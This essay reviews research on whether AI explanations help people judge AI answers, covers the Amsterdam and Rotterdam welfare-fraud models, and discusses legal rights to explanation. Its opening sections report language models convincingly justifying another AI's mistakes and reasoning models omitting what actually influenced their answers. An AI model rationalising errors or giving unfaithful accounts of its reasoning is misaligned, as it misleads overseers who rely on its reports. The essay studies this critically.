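A language model can also write a convincing defence of a mistake. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested three language models on 20 wrong actions by another AI system. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them and Gemini justified 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations presented the mistakes as caution about costs or a way to smooth out demand. They quoted the correct megawatt figures and forecasts, so checking the figures would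 not have revealed the mistakes.

### Do the reasons match the model's behaviour?

One way to test a written reason is to add a detail to the question and see whether the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the added detail when that detail changed the answer and omits it otherwise. Without the second condition, a model could pass by mentioning every detail.

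Many models now write a reasoning trace, which is long working written before the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the traces of three such models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so the trace influences the result. But when asked about this influence, the models systematically left it out of their explanations.

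Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a more favourable picture. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

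Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 of the 30 percentage points left to gain, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

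However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would not have suspected that gender mattered. In income predictions, though, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

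### Five ways to present an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether written reasons help people judge a model's answers. The 125 participants, who had finished high school, judged answers to problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

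One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was right, and a fifth saw reasons for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups after R1 had answered.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people accepted.

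| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons increase false trust, and that only two-sided reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't fully support this. By their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. People who saw the full trace accepted about the same share of wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, but 15 percentage points more of the right ones. People were equally selective with the full trace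 and with two-sided reasons, accepting right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones in both cases.

One-sided reasons fit the researchers' description better, because people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Two-sided reasons had the most desirable result: people accepted seven percentage points more of the right answers and seven points fewer of the wrong ones. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points, and the apparent advantage of two-sided reasons could easily be due to chance.

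The content of the opposing arguments may limit how much they can help. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, without showing that R1 had made any. Arguments like that can be written against any answer, so they help only if readers find them less convincing when the answer is right.

The results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. This table gives accuracy, with false trust in brackets:

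| What people saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasons for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
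| Reasons for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

Two-sided reasons did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. These people may know enough to weigh two arguments without being able to produce either. Among those who could not solve it, the full trace did slightly better on both measures. People who said they knew the answer were less accurate with two-sided reasons than with no explanation, perhaps because the objections made them doubt a sound judgement. The results for this last group are the least reliable, as some of the percentages could come from as few as 13 judgements. This group also had to give their own answer before seeing R1's, so the effect of knowing the subject can't be separated from the effect of deciding first.

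### A probability instead of reasons

A system can also show the probability it assigns to each possible answer without giving reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing these probabilities with showing written reasons on puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Each display had 20 participants, who solved ten puzzles with an AI that was right on six.

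Cohen and colleagues found that people who read fluent explanations corrected 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), while those who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). In the August 2026 revision of their April paper, they report that error correction did not differ significantly across the four AI displays they tested (p = 0.055). They changed their conclusion and now argue that the best form of support depends on the task.

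With groups of only 20, the study could have missed a real difference. But even a real difference might not come from the probabilities alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explained answers, while a specialised puzzle model produced the ones with probabilities, so the two groups had different errors to catch. A list of probabilities also shows the AI's second choice, which gives people who doubt the first a good alternative.

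The revised conclusion is based on a second experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied answers, and again six out of ten were right.

| Task | What accompanied the answer | Right advice followed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | AI's written reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Pattern puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
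| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Reasons by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's written reasons followed correct advice most often and corrected the most errors. Their accuracy was 72.5%, against 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because of a copying mistake. However, follow-up comparisons also support the difference in accuracy.

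Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit logic questions because both are made of words. A reader can compare each step with the passage, but has to translate a reason about a pattern back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative for the logic questions, because the model often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. The two experiments used different models and explanations, so they cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

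### Sounding certain

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of written reasons separately from the quality of the reasoning in *Seeing the Reasoning*, a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI. Their 68 participants each saw six answers to factual questions, half with sound reasoning and half with flawed reasoning. Each explanation ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither.

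People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the explanation sounded certain, 84% when it sounded hesitant and 91% when it had no sentence expressing either. Tone therefore influenced people at least as much as the quality of the reasoning did, although the researchers had assigned tone without regard to quality. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

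The experiment doesn't show that people catch wrong answers by reading the reasons. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed explanation places Miami in California before reaching that conclusion. A person who rejects this answer has noticed the bad reasoning but made the wrong decision. If the other questions worked the same way, the fall from 94% to 86% is a rise in under-reliance.

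Tone can also do harm that doesn't show up in trust ratings. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a confident tone reduced people's odds of noticing a flaw in the reasoning by about 39%, but hardly changed their trust or their agreement with the answer.

### Explaining and persuading

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion as communication intended to change what people believe or do. An explanation can do that too. If it leads people to accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, it has persuaded them without helping them judge which answers are right.

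An explanation can be persuasive without sounding pushy. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict incomes or students' results with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the text became more persuasive. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

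The instructions to the model matter as much as the style of its reasons. For the one-sided reasons in the exam experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek V3 to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was, so even a calm, well-organised reply would argue for only one side.

Users may not notice the difference, because they often like text that doesn't help them. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems with an AI's help. Summaries of the AI's reasoning raised trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but people did no better than with the answer alone. Full traces made them do worse. People with full traces were among the most accurate in the exam experiment, but they only had to judge a finished answer, while people in this experiment were solving problems and saw the trace before the answer. In *Do Cognitively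 Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers also found R1's raw traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

People's preferences about layout can also mislead designers. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding planted errors. With the preferred formats, people raised more false alarms about correct solutions, and high trust often came with little willingness to check. In *Graphionale* (2026), drawing the reasons as a graph reduced over-trust but increased under-trust among people who enjoy thinking hard, and it made trust less accurate on visual problems.

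### What each design costs

In the exam experiment, people said in 83% of cases that one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But the one-sided reasons came from another model that had seen only the question and the answer, while the trace was R1's own working. One-sided reasons also lead people to accept more wrong answers.

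Two-sided reasons scored 72.4% on the same question, and they take longer to read, since the instructions allowed 250 words for each side. They also reduce the uptake of good advice. Compared with one-sided reasons, people accepted 6.3 points fewer of the right answers and 11.1 points fewer of the wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and these effects hold, two-sided reasons lead to more correct judgements when:

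11.1 × (1 − *p*) > 6.3 × *p*

This is true when *p* is below about 64%. With a more accurate AI, the good advice people reject outweighs the errors they catch, unless accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to about 84%. The estimates behind these figures are imprecise, but it is clear enough that objections are most useful when the AI is often wrong or its errors are serious.

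Probabilities take little time to read, and their effect on satisfaction depends on the task. People rated them clearer than written reasons for the pattern puzzles (4.42 against 3.50 out of 5) but less clear for the logic questions (3.74 against 4.40). On the puzzles, people with probabilities followed correct advice 8.4 percentage points less often than people with written reasons, but corrected the AI's errors 21.3 points more often. By the same calculation, the two formats break even when the AI is about 72% accurate. On the logic questions, people with probabilities did worse on both measures, so written reasons would be better at any level of AI accuracy.

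Asking people to decide first means they answer every question twice, and it can make them hold on to their first answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve pattern puzzles alone, then see the AI's answer, and then an explanation. When the AI was right and contradicted them, the students switched to its answer only 65% of the time. When the AI contradicted them, the least confident adopted its answer in 82% of cases and the most confident in 36%. The explanation made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

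Everyone in that experiment decided first, so it can't show how much good advice they would have taken otherwise. In other studies, deciding first removed the extra errors that visible weights had caused in the apartment experiments, but made no detectable difference to final accuracy in skin diagnosis. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning first, which might do more than asking for an answer, but they did not test it.

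The system could also choose when to involve the person's judgement. Cohen and colleagues calculated the results on the puzzles if the AI's answer had been used whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have followed 95.0% of the right advice and corrected 31.2% of the errors, for an accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people shown the probabilities. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test with new people. It would also fail on the logic questions whenever the model was confidently wrong, while a written argument gave people a better chance of noticing those errors.

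## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: criteria opened to public scrutiny

The people in these experiments could accept or reject an AI's answers, but they had no say in whether the system should be used. Amsterdam's city government asked welfare recipients whether it should use Smart Check, a model it had developed to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted the model to be explainable and fair. It tried Smart Check on real applicants in 2023, then dropped it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project.

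Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and do so more accurately. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

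### Fifteen factors

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Amsterdam chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each factor, showing how the score changes with that factor's value, and adds up the results. Some versions also include curves for pairs of factors. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, one goal of the pilot was to make the selection of people for investigation more transparent.

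The public could read about the model in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database. The entry listed the kinds of data used, such as "information about assets", but not their weights. It also stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still makes that claim and marks the algorithm as out of use, but it does not give the pilot's results.

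Journalists saw much more. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately. The reporters eventually had several versions of the model and could invent applicants to see how each version scored them. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so officials ran tests the reporters had written and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that officials could have altered these totals, though the reporters saw no sign of it. A more practical problem was that the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

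### What welfare recipients objected to

In late 2021, the developers presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. They explained its purpose, the data and factors it used, and how they had tested it for bias. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment.

The version of the model that the Participation Council saw used year of birth, and members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The developers then removed age and some other factors. But the council also objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Removing factors did not settle either complaint, and the members stopped taking part.

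If 3% of applicants committed fraud, the model would process the data of about 97 other applicants for every three fraudulent ones. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that the model looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the search is worth it.

Members also feared errors. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot. Henk Kroon, an advocate at a welfare recipients' union, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

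Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole group would ever have supported the model, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. They had some reason to. In the national childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch authorities used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," van der Vliet said of Smart Check, so disclosing the factors can hardly have caused that distrust.

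### Bias that the list of factors did not reveal

The developers tested their first model on recent applications in May 2022. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Neither nationality nor gender was among its factors, but other factors can carry the same information, so reading the list of factors would not have revealed the problem. The city found it by comparing results between groups, which required data on nationality and gender that the model did not use.

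How biased a model looks also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

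Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. A model that makes errors generally cannot equalise all of these rates if one group's applications need investigation more often than the other's. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality, and less to those with a non-Western one, among cases that had deserved investigation. They did the opposite for cases that had not deserved it. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

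Among applicants who needed no investigation, the model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and the correction widened that gap. Someone reading the public register would not have seen the correction, because reweighting the cases does not change which factors a model uses.

### The pilot and its end

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

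| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The strength of this evidence of bias depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and one applicant in ten was wrongly flagged, the gap would be about two percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, so it could easily be due to chance. If one in five were wrongly flagged, the gap would be about twice its standard error and harder to dismiss. The city's own evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive.

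It is also unclear whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers. They had earlier shown bias in the same direction as the model, and the two could not be compared directly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The journalists found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. They suspect the threshold was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the journalists found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

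In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and council members agreed the following April. The project had been conditional on the city being able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. A pilot of this size could hardly have provided that certainty, even for a fair model. De Koning's team had wanted about another year of testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure.

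The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

### Rotterdam's 315 factors

Rotterdam had used a much less restrained model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the model's 315 factors included age, gender, the length of a person's last romantic relationship and whether they played sports. Fifty-four were caseworkers' subjective assessments. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the model used only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

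Language criteria drew objections early on. In 2021, Rotterdam's Court of Audit, the city's official auditor, warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, asked whether using low literacy indirectly let ethnic background into the model. In a letter, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged the city council to stop profiling people with algorithms until it was clear whether this was lawful.

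The city paused the model that year, well before journalists published their reconstruction of it in 2023, so their work can't explain the pause. It did let people see how the model treated them. Getting the material took nearly two years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random.

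For the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old welfare recipient, entered her details into the reconstruction. Investigators had looked into her finances twice and found no wrongdoing. When she changed the gender from male to female, her score rose from just over 0.4 to 0.51. "This is crazy," she said. Having an adult son who lived elsewhere also raised her score, and she asked what he had to do with it. Her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

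The model that scored Ceelie combined 500 decision trees, which applied different tests to men and women. The same change could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, so the increase of about 0.1 in Ceelie's score is not a fixed weight for being a woman. Amsterdam's model was easier to explain in this respect. Its factors also look much more defensible, and the most disputed one, age, had been removed before the pilot.

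### Rejecting a system whose criteria are known

Ceelie objected to particular factors, but she also said "I'm not a number" and wanted the city to call her instead of scoring her. The Participation Council kept opposing Smart Check after the developers removed the factors it disliked. A clearer chart would not have resolved either objection. Online experiments rarely pick up this kind of objection because participants report how far they trust a model or whether they accept its advice, and are seldom asked whether the model should exist.

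Nobody tested how well the Participation Council's members understood the model, though they knew enough about it to single out year of birth. There was also no comparison group that heard about the model without seeing its factors, so we can't tell whether openness made the members more or less hostile. The 15 members, some of them professional advocates, may not have represented all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients.

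Welfare recipients elsewhere also appear to be warier of AI than other people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, who chose between a slower decision by a human official and a faster one by an AI that wrongly rejected more applicants. Recipients were less willing to accept the AI. Other people overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. Telling people they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the general public's trust in a system is a poor guide to how the people subject to it will react.

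Explainability was also supposed to help Amsterdam's staff. An employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, and the city planned training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much. However, the bias figures count the model's flags, so they do not measure whether seeing the reasons helped employees reject mistaken flags.

De Zwart has asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model might use much of the same information about income, assets and housing as Smart Check. Presenting it to a group like the Participation Council would be a good way to find out how much of the opposition to Smart Check was about its purpose.

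## Refused applicants and losing parties: explaining a decision to the person it affects

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a bad credit risk. She wanted to know the reasons for the rating so that she could challenge it, whereas participants in most of the experiments were deciding whether to accept advice. Her case led to the main European judgment on what companies must tell people assessed in this way.

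### A refused phone contract

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments to other businesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. When the woman, known as CK, tried to get this information, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to disclose more, citing a trade secret (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

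In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, although the firm had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court, and the judges in this second case saw clear signs that the firm's information was false. The score it had disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

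An expert advised the judges that the firm should disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of the expert's list EU law required. Instead of adopting the list, the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which data the firm had used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she also had to be able to understand how the firm had used them. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every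 step in the calculation, because people can't easily understand either.

The Court based this on the purpose of the right. The GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. A formula can describe the system accurately and still be useless to someone like CK. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is clear but does not describe what the system did.

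A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The procedure also lets someone outside the company compare the original information with the explanation.

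### Exact values and ranges

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of €2,400 instead of €2,000, you would have got the contract".

*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, published in April 2026, compared two kinds of counterfactual. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw SHAP shares. A third group saw a point counterfactual, a single set of exact values that would have lowered the prediction by 50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gave a range for each factor, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of exactly 95.

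This table shows how much smaller people's pricing errors were than those of the group without an explanation:

| Explanation | Reduction in error (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Exact values | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 0.16 | Below 0.05 |

The experiment supports using ranges, since only ranges did significantly better than no explanation. The researchers conclude from this that ranges are superior, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and 0.16 is not much more than 0.12. The experiment therefore does not show that ranges work better than exact values.

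It is also doubtful whether the ranges improved understanding. People could see the AI's prediction when they made these estimates, so smaller errors may only mean that they used it better. When they guessed what the AI would predict for 20 new houses, no group did significantly better than the others.

To measure trust, the researchers asked people to choose whether to estimate the prices of 30 more houses themselves or let the AI do it. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. The estimated odds were about 54 times as high, which is too large to take literally. The effect disappeared for houses with three of their ten facts hidden. People generally made larger errors when they estimated prices themselves, so choosing the AI was sensible. But the researchers tested only one model, and ranges might have raised trust in a bad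 model just as much.

A range could help a refused applicant avoid a second refusal, though this experiment did not test that. Exact values often lie just past the point where the decision changes, so an applicant who aims for them and falls slightly short could be refused again. A range shows how much the values can vary and still lead to approval.

### Surprising reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Like the European judgment, these rules require faithful explanations, because the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

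The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on applying them to complex models. Under the 2022 guidance, lenders cannot excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault explains.

The CFPB's later guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), deals with reasons that may surprise applicants. Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and the bureau warned them not to simply tick the closest entry. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thought the profession affected future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of their shopping would probably have to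 name the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a lender of limiting credit for customers who used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The vague reason, "insufficient projected income", might well earn the lender more trust than the specific one, "profession". Most people expect a low income to count against an applicant, but profession may seem an odd factor to use. However, an applicant given the vague reason may send in payslips that cannot change the result, while one given the specific reason can check whether the lender recorded the right job, or argue that the factor is unfair. Applicants may still wonder why their profession mattered, because lenders do not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

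The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both pieces of guidance as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to Mondaq's *CFPB rescinds 67 guidance documents* (2025), the bureau decided to reissue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance.

Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The official commentary on the regulation also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if applicants may not see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. Lenders no longer have the bureau's examples, such as the one about professions, to guide them, and applicants can no longer cite those examples as the bureau's current view.

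The CFPB (2026) has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Its summary does not mention the duty to give reasons, but one change may affect how applicants can use those reasons. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that, under the new rule, the Act does not authorise claims based on disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. A woman who learns that a lender counted her women's college against her may therefore find it harder to challenge the refusal under this Act.

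### When a person makes the final decision

CK's right under the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. This could exclude many decision support systems, since a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Two newer EU laws go further. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article, compares the three rights:

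| Law | Decisions covered | What people can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, human intervention and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant adverse effects that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

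The credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more areas than the credit rules do, including recruitment and life and health insurance. It applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act.

It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

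The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date did not change. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of them to Article 86. The Article 86 right therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and companies could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until the rules for such systems apply in December 2027. Until then, refused applicants have a stronger claim under the GDPR or the credit rules.

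### Explanations and appeals in court

People who lose a court case can often appeal, and explanations may affect whether they do. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation. A press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average scores on scales from 1 to 7:

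| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release's title overstates the result. Explanations raised trust considerably, but only to around the middle of the scale, and people who read them were still more inclined to appeal than not.

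The two explanations also lowered the intention to appeal by similar amounts. The explanation of the recommendation lowered it by 0.93 points and the general description of how an AI works by 0.80, although the general description gives the losing party no information about whether the ruling in their case was right.

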